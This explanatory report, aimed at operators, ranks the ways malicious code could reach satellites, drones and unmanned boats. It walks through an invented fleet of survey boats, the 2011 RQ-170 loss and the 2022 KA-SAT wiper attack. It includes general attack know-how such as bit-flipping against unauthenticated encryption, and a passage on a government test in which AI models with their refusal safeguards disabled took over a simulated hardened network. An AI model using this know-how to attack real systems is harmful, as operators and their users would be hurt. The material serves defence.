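# Malicious code sent to autonomous systems over satellite and radio links: how it could arrive and how to keep it out

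## What must happen before a transmission runs as code

An autonomous system is a machine that senses and acts for long periods without a person steering it. Examples include satellites, delivery drones, unmanned boats and some farm and factory machines. Many use AI to interpret sensor data. Operators still send most of these machines orders and new software over satellite or radio links, because visiting a machine for every software fix is impractical. An attacker could use the same links to send malicious code, meaning software that the attacker wants the machine to run.

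A radio transmission runs as code only if equipment on the machine turns it into bits, lets the bits past several checks, and gives them to a processor as instructions. Receiving a hostile signal is therefore not enough to infect a machine.

### The parts of a remotely run machine

The example here and later is an invented company that runs 200 unmanned boats, which survey the seabed and stay at sea for months. Each boat has a 256 kbit/s satellite link, a control computer, and a 100 MB obstacle-recognition model.

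The boat's sensors are cameras, radar, sonar, a GPS receiver, and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation. The control computer reads them, runs the model, and calculates the rudder and throttle settings. A satellite modem connects the boat to a commercial satellite service. The modem is a separate computer with its own firmware, the stored software that makes its hardware work. The ground segment consists of the company's control room on land and the satellite provider's antennas and networks there. The provider uses one of those networks, the management network, to configure and update its customers' modems.

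Other machines have much the same layout. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes a small drone as an onboard computer, a flight controller that keeps the aircraft stable, a GPS module, other sensors, a radio and a ground station. A satellite differs in that its operator usually sends orders over a command link, a radio channel separate from the one that carries users' data. The survey boats have no such channel, and their orders travel as ordinary data across somebody else's network.

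The boats receive four kinds of transmission. The fleet and the sizes below are invented, and the times assume that the link runs at full speed without interruption.

| What the operator sends | Example | Size | Time at 256 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "Hold position" | 100 bytes | 3 milliseconds |
| Settings | Speed limits, address of the update server | 20 kB | 0.6 seconds |
| Software | New version of the control program | 40 MB | 21 minutes |
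| Model weights | New obstacle-recognition model | 100 MB | 52 minutes |

A command selects something the boat's software can already do. Settings change how the software does it, and new software replaces the instructions themselves. Model weights are numbers learned in training. Replacing them doesn't change the program that reads them, but it may make the boat steer straight at something it used to avoid.

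An attacker needs only a few milliseconds of access to send a forged command, but most of an hour to send a hostile model. Short messages deserve as much protection as long ones, because a settings change that names a different update server could cause the boat to fetch the hostile model on its own.

### The chain from antenna to rudder

Suppose that an attacker has written a tampered control program and wants one of the boats to run it.

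The boat must first receive the transmission. *SATBLEED* (Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues, 2026), a security study of the radio modules in small low-orbit satellites, describes what reaching such a satellite requires. An attacker on the ground needs a directional antenna, enough transmitting power, and a correction for the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that the satellite's motion causes. Each pass overhead lasts only minutes and comes a few times a day, and the authorities that monitor the radio spectrum may locate a transmitter that keeps trying. These conditions make an attack harder but don't rule it out, and the study notes that an attacker can reach a satellite with adapted amateur-radio equipment and hardware on open sale.

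Next, the modem must accept the bits as a valid frame. A receiver puts out a continuous stream of bits, much of it noise, and the modem searches the stream for frames, which are blocks with a recognisable start, an address, a length and a checksum. The checksum is a number computed from the frame's contents, and the modem uses it to discard frames that arrived damaged. Anyone who knows the format can compute a correct checksum without any secret, so a valid frame shows only that the sender followed the format.

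Authentication checks whether the sender holds a key that outsiders lack. One satellite radio module in the SATBLEED study can discard every packet whose authentication tag, a short value computed from the message and a secret key, is missing or wrong. Commands can enter such a satellite only through the radio module, so Planta and colleagues conclude that when the module enforces this check, an outsider without the key cannot reach the computers behind it.

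Whatever passes goes to a parser, the code that interprets a message as, for example, a heading or one fragment of an update. A sound parser rejects what it cannot interpret, but a faulty one can let an attacker bypass the remaining steps. If a message overruns the memory set aside for it, its bytes may overwrite values that determine which instructions the processor runs next. The attacker's bytes can then run as code immediately, without being installed. Some parsing has to come before authentication, because the equipment must read a frame to find the authentication tag in it. People without a key can therefore exploit a flaw in that early code, so designers want it to be short and simple. Even this kind of attack depends on a particular flaw in a particular program, and the same signal has no effect on a boat without that flaw.

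The whole tampered program must then reach the boat's storage. Code held only in working memory disappears at the next restart, so an attacker who wants to keep control has to write to permanent storage. At 256 kbit/s, a 40 MB program takes at least 21 minutes to arrive.

A stored file does nothing until something starts it, such as the installer, the start-up sequence or a scheduled task. Secure boot, a check at start-up that lets a device run only software with a valid digital signature, can stop an attack at this point even if it has succeeded at every earlier step.

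Finally, the running code must be able to control something that matters. Malicious code on the boat's modem can cut the boat off from shore, but the modem isn't wired to the rudder. To steer the boat, the attacker must get from the modem into the control computer, which means repeating much of the chain on a second machine. How hard this is depends on what the designers allowed the modem to do. Satellite designers have often allowed a great deal. Planta and colleagues describe a common weakness in which all commands carry equal authority once the satellite has accepted them.

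One broken link stops a given attack, but several of the seven links can fail as defences at the same time. Someone who steals the company's update-signing key gets past authentication, the installer's check and secure boot.

### What the cryptographic checks prove

Most of the defences in that chain come down to four tools, and people mix them up constantly, encryption and authentication above all.

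A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a ten-letter word or the whole obstacle model. Changing one bit of the model changes about half the bits of the hash, and no one has found a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A boat that has the correct hash can therefore detect any alteration. But it needs a trustworthy way to get that hash, because an attacker who can replace the file can also replace a hash sent with it on the same link.

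An authentication tag lets the boat check that a message came from someone who holds a secret key. The sender computes the tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the key *k* and the message *m*, using a message authentication code (MAC). The boat repeats the computation with its own copy of *k* and compares the result with the tag it received. Someone without the key can do no better than guess, and each guess at an *n*-bit tag succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. For 128 bits, that is about one in 3 × 10³⁸, but guessing becomes practical if the tag is much shorter.

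The limitation is that each boat holds the same key as the control room. If all 200 boats share one key, a thief who tows away one boat and extracts the key can make valid tags for the other 199. Giving each boat its own key limits the damage to the stolen boat, but the operator must then look after 200 keys on land.

A digital signature removes the need for a shared secret. The company keeps a private key on land, and every boat carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. The thief therefore cannot sign anything with the key on the stolen boat. The signer computes the file's hash and signs that, so a signature on the 100 MB model is no longer than one on a command. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long and takes two milliseconds to send over the boats' link. Signatures suit software and models especially well, since one signed file can go to the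 whole fleet.

Encryption hides the contents of a message from anyone without the key, but plain encryption does not prove who sent the message, even if it decrypts properly. Many ciphers combine the message *m*, bit by bit, with a secret stream of bits *s* to produce the encrypted message *c* = *m* ⊕ *s*, where ⊕ flips a bit of the message wherever the stream has a 1. If an attacker flips one bit of *c* on its way to the boat, the same bit of the decrypted message flips. Suppose an encrypted order sets a speed of 4 knots, 0100 in binary, and the attacker can guess where the number sits in the message. Flipping the first bit of that number in *c* changes the decrypted speed to 1100, or 12 knots. The attacker does not need the key, and the boat decrypts the altered order without any sign of an error.

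With public-key encryption, anyone who has the boat's public key can encrypt a message to it, so successful decryption does not show who sent the message.

In one of the modules that Planta and colleagues studied, encrypting the traffic that passes through to the satellite's other computers does not protect the module's own control functions. Those stay open to outsiders unless the operator also switches on authentication tags. Modern protocols mostly avoid this separate choice by using authenticated encryption, which encrypts a message and attaches a tag to it in one operation.

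None of these tools alone prevents replay or misuse of a key. In a replay, an attacker records a genuine order and sends it again later, which can work because a tag or signature does not expire by itself. The boat can reject the copy only if the authenticated part of the order includes something that changes each time, such as a counter. A valid signature also does not prove that an authorized person used the key, so an intruder inside the ground segment may be able to send valid messages. Similarly, the attackers who disabled Viasat's satellite modems in 2022 worked from within the provider's management network.

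### Attacks that install nothing

Many reports of "hacked" drones describe attacks, such as jamming, in which no foreign code ran on the aircraft. Signed updates don't prevent jamming. A better antenna can help, but it won't stop malicious code signed with a stolen key.

Jamming drowns a signal in noise. It doesn't change the machine's software, but it can trigger the machine's emergency routine. Sharifi and colleagues report that a small drone that loses its control link may hover, fly home or make a forced landing, depending on its configuration.

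Eavesdropping copies a transmission without altering it. In 2009, US forces found that militants in Iraq had been downloading live video from Predator drones with cheap off-the-shelf software, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The video was unencrypted, and encrypting it would have been the right remedy.

Forged commands are closer to malicious code. Sharifi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers injected control commands into a drone over its Wi-Fi link, which relied on WEP, an encryption scheme long known to be weak. The drone carried out the injected commands, but it used its manufacturer's own software to do so.

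GPS spoofing, the sending of false navigation signals, works through a sensor. The receiver picks up a counterfeit signal and computes a wrong position, and the control computer, though working correctly, steers by that position. Civil GPS signals are neither encrypted nor authenticated, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012). In June 2012 Humphreys's team exploited this to take over a civilian drone in mid-flight. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls the test the first known unequivocal demonstration that spoofing can commandeer a drone.

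By contrast, a 2011 case did involve malicious code, but the radio link apparently played no part in it. A virus infected the ground cockpits at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which pilots flew Predator and Reaper drones, and logged the pilots' keystrokes. *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, a Christian Science Monitor article about a more famous incident, mentions the virus briefly.

### The lost RQ-170

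On 29 November 2011 the CIA lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone. Days later Iran showed the aircraft on television, largely intact. It is still disputed whether anyone hacked the drone over the air, although people have cited the case ever since as proof that an enemy can hack a military drone this way.

The Iranian version comes from an unnamed engineer who spoke to The Christian Science Monitor. By this account, Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communication links, which made it switch to autopilot, and then sent false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said they did this "without having to crack the remote-control signals". Even the boldest account of the episode therefore involves jamming and false data, but no forged commands or installed code.

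US specialists doubted that Iran could have done even that much. They told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft at perhaps 40,000 feet, jam an encrypted military GPS signal at that height for a long time, and replace it with a false signal that the drone's systems would accept. Dennis Gormley, an expert on unmanned aircraft at the University of Pittsburgh, thought that Iran's air defences could not have detected the drone. Aeronautical engineers added that it navigated mainly by inertial sensors, which no radio signal can falsify. Most of the experts thought it more likely that the drone had a mechanical or other failure and then glided roughly to the ground.

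US officials had another reason to suspect a malfunction. Dawn (2011) reported that the drone's programming should have brought it back to base if it lost its data link. This is decent evidence against jamming alone, but much weaker evidence against the engineer's story, in which the false GPS signals exploited that automatic return.

The CIA's review took ten weeks. According to Fox News, investigators came to believe that one of the drone's three main data streams had sent bad information to its operator, who may then have landed it by mistake. A congressional official familiar with the review said the cause was a US technical problem, not Iranian interference or jamming. But a former intelligence official told the same outlet that the review could not reproduce the fault. Iran Times reported that General Norton Schwartz, then head of the US Air Force, later said the service understood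 the cause but declined to name it.

A malfunction seems more likely, mainly because the Iranian version requires several difficult steps to have worked in a row, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question. The officials who ruled out interference were mostly anonymous, and both they and the engineer had an interest in the answer. The Texas test showed only that spoofing works on a civilian drone with unprotected GPS, which is a much easier target than a military receiver.

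The same argument continues over newer drones. In November 2026 the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that it had disrupted the controls of a US MQM-170 near the Strait of Hormuz, taken over its flight guidance and landed it intact. *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that Iran counted it as the eighth drone captured intact in the area. By 6 December the count had reached ten, according to *Iran captures 10th US drone in Strait of Hormuz using electronic warfare* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. US Central Command had called an earlier claim of this kind false, and Iran had published no verifiable technical details of its method, as Libertad Digital's *Irán dice que ha capturado un dron estadounidense MQM-170 cerca de Ormuz* (2026) noted. When Iran took an American underwater drone near the strait, Central Command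 confirmed the loss but said the vehicle had "malfunctioned", in a statement to NOTUS (*U.S. Central Command Says American Drone Captured by Iran ‘Malfunctioned’*). Iran's claim that it took over the MQM-170's flight guidance could describe false GPS signals or forged commands, neither of which requires malicious code.

Part of the trouble in 2011 was that the best evidence was on the aircraft, which had landed in Iran. The operator of the survey boats can avoid this problem by having each boat regularly send a few small records to land. A log of radio noise would show jamming. A growing gap between the GPS position and the inertial estimate would point to false navigation signals or to a faulty sensor. Comparing the commands each boat accepted with those the control room sent would expose forgeries and replays. Comparing hashes of the installed software and model with those of the official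 releases would reveal most tampering with stored files. It would not reveal code that runs only in working memory, and it would not work if malicious code already controlled the program that reports the hashes.

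## Ranking the routes by which malicious code can arrive

An attacker who wants to run a tampered control program on the survey boats can often take over a sender whose messages the boats already accept more easily than they can find a flaw in the boats' own checks. A list of routes therefore starts with the company itself, followed by everyone else who can already change what runs on a boat.

### Making the list

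The company makes the list by taking an inventory of the boat. For each computer aboard, including the small ones inside the sonar and the engine controller, it writes down every connection that can receive data and everyone who can send data through that connection. Connections that a manufacturer installed for its own technicians are easy to miss because nobody at the company uses them.

For most fleets the inventory comes down to five routes:

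- the operator's own update system
- the communications provider
- the manufacturer or one of its suppliers
- another device on the same network
- direct transmission to the machine's receiver

To rank the routes, the company has to work out what an attacker would need for each, how many machines one success would reach, and who would notice. It won't find good figures for how often each route succeeds, so a precise risk score would be mostly guesswork. The number of machines reached is much easier to count. An attack that compromises one boat would have to succeed 200 times as often to do the same total damage as one that compromises the whole fleet of 200. With a difference that large, the company can rank the two routes even when the odds of success are very uncertain.

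### The operator's own update system

On this route, the attacker publishes an update as the company would. That usually takes the login of an engineer who can release software, or control of the server that holds the releases. If the boats check digital signatures, the attacker also needs the company's signing key, or a way to make the company's signing computer sign the tampered file. A disloyal employee may already have all of this.

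Logins often leak. Kratos' *Threat Briefing Year in Review 2026 Space Threat Assessment* reports that in January researchers identified dozens of aerospace and defence organisations whose cloud credentials had leaked through infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers. Kratos sells satellite ground systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. A leaked login also doesn't mean that anyone used it, let alone to alter a machine's software. Still, one infected home laptop could be enough to start an attack on the boats if it belongs to the engineer who releases updates.

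Some attackers pick such people deliberately. In Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026), Clémence Poirier of ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies describes a campaign by a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group emailed aerospace companies about a real annual conference, the Abu Dhabi Space Debate, in order to install malicious code and collect data. It is unclear how many recipients were deceived.

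One tampered release can reach all 200 boats as fast as they download it. The satellite provider would see an ordinary update from the usual sender, so only the company is well placed to notice the tampering, by checking the hashes that the boats report against a list of correct ones. An intruder on the release server could also change a list stored there, so the company should keep it on a separate computer.

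### The communications provider

An attacker who takes this route must break into the provider's management network and learn how it configures customers' modems. That is harder than stealing one engineer's password, but it gives access to far more machines. The 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network disrupted over 40,000 terminals across Europe, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why cyber resilience in space is essential for economic security* (2025). The same article mentions a software failure at Starlink in July 2025 that cut off millions of users around the world. No attacker was involved, but the outage suggests how far a fault in one provider's software can spread.

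Malicious code that arrives this way lands first on the modem. If it disables the modem, the company loses contact with the boats and notices within minutes, so a patient intruder would keep the modem working. Space4Peace's *The race to defend satellites from cyberattacks* describes how hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state got into several American telecoms companies and, by mid-2025, into Viasat. Viasat said that the intruders did not affect its services or obtain customer data. Customers watching for outages would have seen nothing unusual, so they would have had to rely on Viasat to detect the breach and tell them.

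### The manufacturer or a supplier

Makers of connected machines often keep remote access so they can diagnose faults and send fixes. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, tested what such access allows. It examined two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL. The tests took place inside a mountain, where the rock blocked outside radio signals.

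Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. Yutong could also access the control system for the battery and power supply, and Ruter concluded that the company could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates. Ruter also found that the Yutong bus's cameras had no internet connection.

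Yutong replied that it strictly follows the laws of the places where its vehicles operate. It said it stores European vehicle data, encrypted, in a data centre in Frankfurt and uses the data only for maintenance and improvements. This addresses concerns about data leaving the bus, but Ruter's main finding was about what Yutong could send to the bus, which has little to do with where the data is stored. The test showed that Yutong had this access but did not show that it had misused it, and makers in other countries keep similar access to their vehicles.

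A government could also order Yutong to use its access to the buses, and an intruder on the company's update servers could use it without the company's knowledge. Either could reach every connected bus of that type, in any city. The operator might have no warning, because the maker's traffic goes through the bus's own SIM card rather than the operator's network. Ruter said it would set stricter security requirements for new buses and work on delaying incoming signals, so that its staff could examine an update before it reached a bus.

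A machine that accepts no remote updates, like the VDL bus, cannot be attacked by this route. However, a technician has to visit it for every fix. An operator can manage this when buses return to a depot each night, but it is harder with the survey boats, which are at sea for months.

An attacker can exploit a manufacturer's suppliers of parts and software either by tampering with a product before it ships, which requires access to the supplier, or by finding a flaw in the genuine product, which may only require buying one. Planta and colleagues studied radio modules from vendors whose products have flown on more than a hundred small-satellite missions. They note that an attacker can buy such a module, study its firmware at leisure, and use any flaw against satellites already in orbit. By matching their findings with public telemetry, they inferred that at least 28 satellites were probably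 vulnerable to a lasting takeover.

*Space Threat Landscape* (2025), by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also treats complex supply chains and off-the-shelf parts as a weakness of commercial satellites. It assesses threats from development to decommissioning. The early stages matter here because a part can carry malicious code before the operator sends the first command.

Some statistical evidence suggests that attackers are choosing targets with more reach. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026), which uses a database of cyber operations across all sectors, reports that recorded operations against the EU fell from 211 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, while the number of EU targets they affected rose from 357 to 388. The average operation hit about 2.2 targets, up from 1.7. The researchers consider this consistent with a rise in attacks on supply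 chains and digital providers. The change is modest, though, and a few large incidents could account for much of it.

### Another device on the same network

A boat's control computer may reject connections from the internet but accept messages from devices on the boat's own network without checking them. An attacker can exploit this by first taking over the least protected device, such as a camera that still has its factory password or a contractor's laptop that connects in harbour, and then using it to send messages to the control computer.

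Small satellites have the same problem. Planta and colleagues explain that the modules in these satellites commonly plug into a standard connector and share its data lines, because the designer often cannot choose which pins carry which connection. Malicious code on one module can then move to the others.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need an initial foothold. In October 2026 attackers began interfering with the refrigeration systems of hundreds of French supermarkets, then moved on to other European countries. The security company DomainTools attributes their success to default passwords and to controllers that anyone could reach over the internet.

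The number of machines this route reaches depends on the network's layout. Many operators use a private mobile or satellite network, a closed section of a carrier's network reserved for their own devices. This keeps outsiders out but does not by itself stop the devices from connecting to one another. If the boats' modems can exchange data freely, malicious code on one boat can try to spread to the other 199. The company is unlikely to notice traffic between devices on the same boat unless the boat records it and sends a summary to land.

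### Direct transmission to the receiver

Direct transmission requires no stolen password or network access. The obstacles are physical, and the operator of a satellite in low orbit can estimate them.

Short passes protect a satellite fairly well against large uploads but hardly at all against single commands. A satellite at an altitude of 500 km circles the Earth in about 94 minutes. Seen from any one place, it stays more than 10 degrees above the horizon for only about 28 of the 360 degrees of its orbit, even on a pass directly overhead. That gives a little over seven minutes of usable time, and many passes are lower and shorter. At 9.6 kbit/s, a modest rate that small satellites use, seven minutes is enough to send about half a megabyte. A 40 MB program like the boats' would take around 80 passes, or 20 days at four passes a day.

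The Doppler shift equals the transmission frequency multiplied by the speed of approach and divided by the speed of light. Near the horizon the satellite approaches at about 7 km/s, which shifts a 435 MHz signal up by about 10 kHz. As the satellite recedes, the signal shifts down by about the same amount. A narrow-band receiver might miss a signal that far off, so the sender has to correct the frequency throughout the pass. Satellite orbits are public and radio amateurs make this correction routinely, so the need for it won't delay a competent attacker for long.

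Distance matters more, because a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. The satellite is 500 km away when directly overhead but about 1,700 km away at 10 degrees above the horizon, so the same transmission arrives more than eleven times weaker at the start of a pass than in the middle. An attacker can compensate with a more powerful transmitter or an antenna that concentrates the signal, but such an antenna must follow the satellite across the sky.

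A satellite's antenna may make an attack easier. Planta and colleagues note that many small satellites rely on antennas that receive from all directions, because a satellite that has lost its orientation must still be able to receive its operator's signals. Such a satellite can also receive an attacker's signals from anywhere below it.

Authorities may locate a persistent transmitter on the ground, but two other positions are harder to detect. An attacker close to a ground station can imitate a satellite at very low power, and an attacker who controls one satellite can transmit to others nearby. Planta and colleagues also discuss hypothetical code that would spread between satellites by itself. Such code has not been seen in orbit, but identical radio modules on many satellites would make it more feasible.

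These limits differ for other orbits. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator at about 36,000 km, has no passes and almost no Doppler shift. A sender can take as long as they like, but has to reach a satellite about 70 times farther away.

An attacker must generally be within radio range to transmit directly to a boat. The boat's satellite antenna points at the sky, so a false satellite signal would have to come from above, perhaps from an aircraft, and pass the provider's checks. Other receivers may be easier to reach. If the boats have Wi-Fi for maintenance in harbour, someone on the quay could try to connect to it. Many vessels also receive AIS, the system by which ships broadcast their identity and position. AIS messages carry no authentication, so anyone transmitting nearby could exploit a flaw in the program that reads them. With any of these routes, the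 attacker reaches only one boat or a handful at a time.

### What recorded attacks show

In *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, Poirier (2026) identified 407 cyber operations against the space sector that year by searching hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. According to Maldonado (2026), in *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite*, none of them hit a satellite in orbit because the systems on the ground are weak.

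Other accounts of the period suggest that the attacks were mostly the kinds any large company faces. Kratos' *Threat Briefing Year in Review 2025 Space Threat Assessment* describes a year of ransomware, data breaches and traffic floods, which overload a website until it stops responding, with few direct attacks on spacecraft. Poirier recorded traffic floods, vandalised websites and leaked data during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Of the 25 operations that Poirier mapped from the first two months of the 2026 war, every one with a known entry point began in the ground segment or in ordinary office systems, and none appears to have affected a satellite.

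A count like this is better evidence of who wants attention than of who is dangerous. *Hacktivism Goes Orbital* (2024), a study of a claimed breach at the Russian space agency, observes that hacktivists, who attack computers for political ends, choose targets mainly for publicity. Their attacks are therefore easy to find by searching Telegram. They also come in bursts. Poirier found more than 67 operations during the 12-day war in June 2025. If the annual count includes them, about a sixth of the year's operations took place in those 12 days.

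Claims can also be false or inflated. In March 2026 an Iranian group called Mobir claimed to have deleted over 500 terabytes of data from the Emirati satellite company Space42 and related firms. Poirier thought the claim was overblown until a video appeared showing someone deleting the company's files. In April the same group claimed to have disrupted the satellite network of Arabsat, a Saudi-based operator, but gave no details. A researcher who counts both claims may therefore be counting an operation that never happened.

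Other operations are counted late or not at all. A 2023 attack on the Russian satellite provider Dozor-Teleport went unconfirmed until August 2025, when the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, a hacktivist group, admitted responsibility, according to Via Satellite's *10 Defining Moments in Cybersecurity and Space in 2025* (2026). An intruder still hiding in an update server doesn't announce the attack. Poirier says the 2026 wartime figure is probably an undercount.

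For the same reasons, the counts are a poor guide to trends. *Hacking the Cosmos*, Poirier's earlier report on the war in Ukraine, covered two and a half years, and Via Satellite's *Trawling Hacker Forums Uncovers Crucial Information on Space Cyber Attacks* gives its total as 124 operations against 57 organisations. A later study found 237 during the Gaza war, a third of them in those 12 days of June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. The increase to 407 in a single year partly reflects a wider scope, since the annual count isn't limited to one war. In June 2026, Bernstein (2026) appeared under the headline *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say*, six days after Poirier had reported fewer visible attacks than in the previous year's war, though more sophisticated ones. Both could be right if they measured different things, but a fleet operator can't base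 a budget on either.

The absence of satellites from the 407 operations still makes it likely that hacktivist groups have not taken one over, because a group that had would very probably have boasted about it. It is much weaker evidence about states, which have strong reasons to keep such an ability secret until they need it.

The identity of the attackers is less clear than their claims suggest. A security company cited by Poirier links Mobir to the Revolutionary Guards. DomainTools compares claims by two hacktivist groups with the French government's formal attribution of the refrigeration attacks to a unit of the Guards. States also may not be the main daily concern. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Just Spies and Saboteurs* reports that the US Space Force tends to discuss attacks by hostile countries, while defenders of commercial satellite companies constantly deal with ordinary cybercrime.

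For the survey company, the type of attacker matters mainly because it suggests a route. Criminals want money and are most likely to come through the office network and lock whatever they find, which could include the update server. Hacktivists look for exposed devices they can screenshot for publicity. States have the resources to spend months inside a provider or supplier. An insider already has access to the update system and may need no outside help.

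### How AI changes attackers' costs

AI could change the ranking by making some routes much cheaper. The most relevant recent evidence is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It describes how two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network that was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every completed run, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

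The conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, so they could act conspicuously without being blocked. A setup error gave them more initial access than the testers intended. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone with $168 can take over a well-monitored company from outside.

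It does weaken small operators' long-held assumption that they aren't worth a skilled attacker's time. A firm with 200 boats was probably an unattractive target when an attack took experts several weeks. If an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, an attacker can try many such firms and exploit whichever attempts succeed. The tests had no defenders, so they don't show how much a quick human or automated response would help. Until someone tests that, it seems sensible for operators to spend more on detecting intruders and rely less on being overlooked.

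The cheaper attacks are those on the company networks of the operator, the provider and the manufacturer. The institute did not test radio links or embedded devices, the small special-purpose computers in modems and engine controllers. An AI model may well help someone analyse a modem's firmware, but the attacker usually still needs the device itself to check whether an attack works. A model also can't lengthen a seven-minute satellite pass or put an antenna within range of a boat. So for now the evidence suggests that AI widens the gap in difficulty between attacks through company networks and attacks by radio.

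### The order for the survey boats

The ranking below assumes that the boats check signatures on updates and authentication tags on orders, and that the control computer's maker can service it remotely.

| Rank | Route | Boats that one success reaches | Computer reached first | Who could notice first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's update system | All 200 | Control computer | The company, by comparing hashes |
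| 2 | The control computer's maker | All 200, and other customers' machines | Control computer | The maker |
| 3 | The satellite provider | All 200, and other customers' machines | Modem | The provider, or the company if boats fall silent |
| 4 | Another device aboard | One, or all 200 if the boats can reach one another | The weakest device | Perhaps nobody |
| 5 | Direct transmission | One or a few | Modem or another receiver | The company, if the boat logs what it receives |

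The company's own update system ranks first because a single stolen login may be enough to start the attack, which, if it succeeds, gives the attacker control of the rudder on every boat.

The maker ranks second and the provider third, but the gap between them is smaller than the gap between first and second. The maker ranks higher because its access leads straight to the control computer, whereas an attacker on the modem still has to get past the checks on orders and updates. On past experience alone, the provider would come second, because a provider's network has already carried a destructive attack to tens of thousands of modems, while the Ruter test showed only what a maker could do. If the boats did not check authentication tags, anyone in control of the provider's network could send them orders, and the provider would share first place. If the company could switch the maker's access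 off and open it only for agreed repairs, the maker would drop below the provider.

The fourth route's rank is the easiest for the company to change. Blocking traffic between boats cuts the route's reach from 200 boats to one, and the provider can often do this by changing settings.

Direct transmission ranks last because an attacker has to approach the boats a few at a time, far out at sea. It would rank first for a small satellite that accepts commands without authentication, since anyone below the satellite with the right equipment could command it.

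## Checking the satellite service that connects the machines

The survey company can't inspect or repair its satellite provider's network, but it can choose the provider carefully and prepare for the modems to fail. The 2022 attack on the KA-SAT network is the best guide to what the company should ask a provider, because the network's owner later described the break-in publicly.

### How one control centre runs thousands of modems

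A satellite provider changes modem settings from its management network, which reaches every modem through the satellite. For a provider with 100,000 customers, changing one setting by hand would take one person about eight years of full-time work, at ten minutes per modem. Servers on the management network also record which modems are online and what software they run. Customers take no part in this and rarely notice it.

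The arrangement works only if the modems carry out the provider's commands. An intruder on the management network may therefore not need a flaw in the modem, because the provider's own tools can send a command to every modem at once. Cydome, a maritime security company, calls a ship's communication device "a single point of failure" in World Ports' *Hacker Group claims to have eliminated communications on 116 Iranian vessels*. By the same reasoning, the management network is a single point of failure for every ship that uses the provider.

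### The attack on KA-SAT

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. At the time of the attack it served 110,000 to 120,000 modems, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. The American company Viasat had bought the satellite and its ground equipment in April 2021. But Skylogic, a subsidiary of Viasat's former partner Eutelsat, still ran the ground segment for Viasat, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*.

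Late in the afternoon of 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, somebody tried to log in to a VPN at a control centre in Turin. A VPN, or virtual private network, lets staff enter an internal network from outside. Several attempts failed before one succeeded hours later. The intruder then reached servers that showed how many modems were online, and from there the server that delivered software updates to the modems, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*.

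That server let the intruder send the modems a wiper, malicious code that erases or overwrites a device's storage so that the device stops working. In *AcidRain*, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen of the security company SentinelOne named and analysed the wiper. AcidRain tries every kind of storage that a modem might have, not just one known place in its memory. It overwrites what it finds and restarts the device. The researchers thought that the attackers either didn't know the modem's firmware well or wanted a tool they could reuse.

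A second attack overlapped with the first. At 03:02 UTC on 24 February, minutes after President Putin announced the invasion, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with hostile traffic. Engineers forced those modems offline, but others took their place. The number of modems online was also falling gradually, and between 04:15 and about 05:00 UTC large numbers across Europe dropped out.

In all, the wiper disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems, more than a third of the network. Even if only half of them failed in those 45 minutes, more than seven were failing every second, which left the engineers no time to intervene. They would have had a better chance earlier, since about half a day passed between the first failed logins and the mass failure. An alert about the failed logins, followed by a phone call to the administrator whose account had just connected, might have been enough to stop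 the attack.

A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, would probably have helped even more. Slowik (2024), in *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident & Implications for Distributed Communication Environments*, notes that the VPN guarding the control centre required only one factor, such as a password. Mark Colaluca, Viasat's chief information security officer, acknowledged in general terms at a 2023 conference that the less sophisticated part of the attack "probably could have been mitigated" with "a little bit more hygiene" and a few extra measures.

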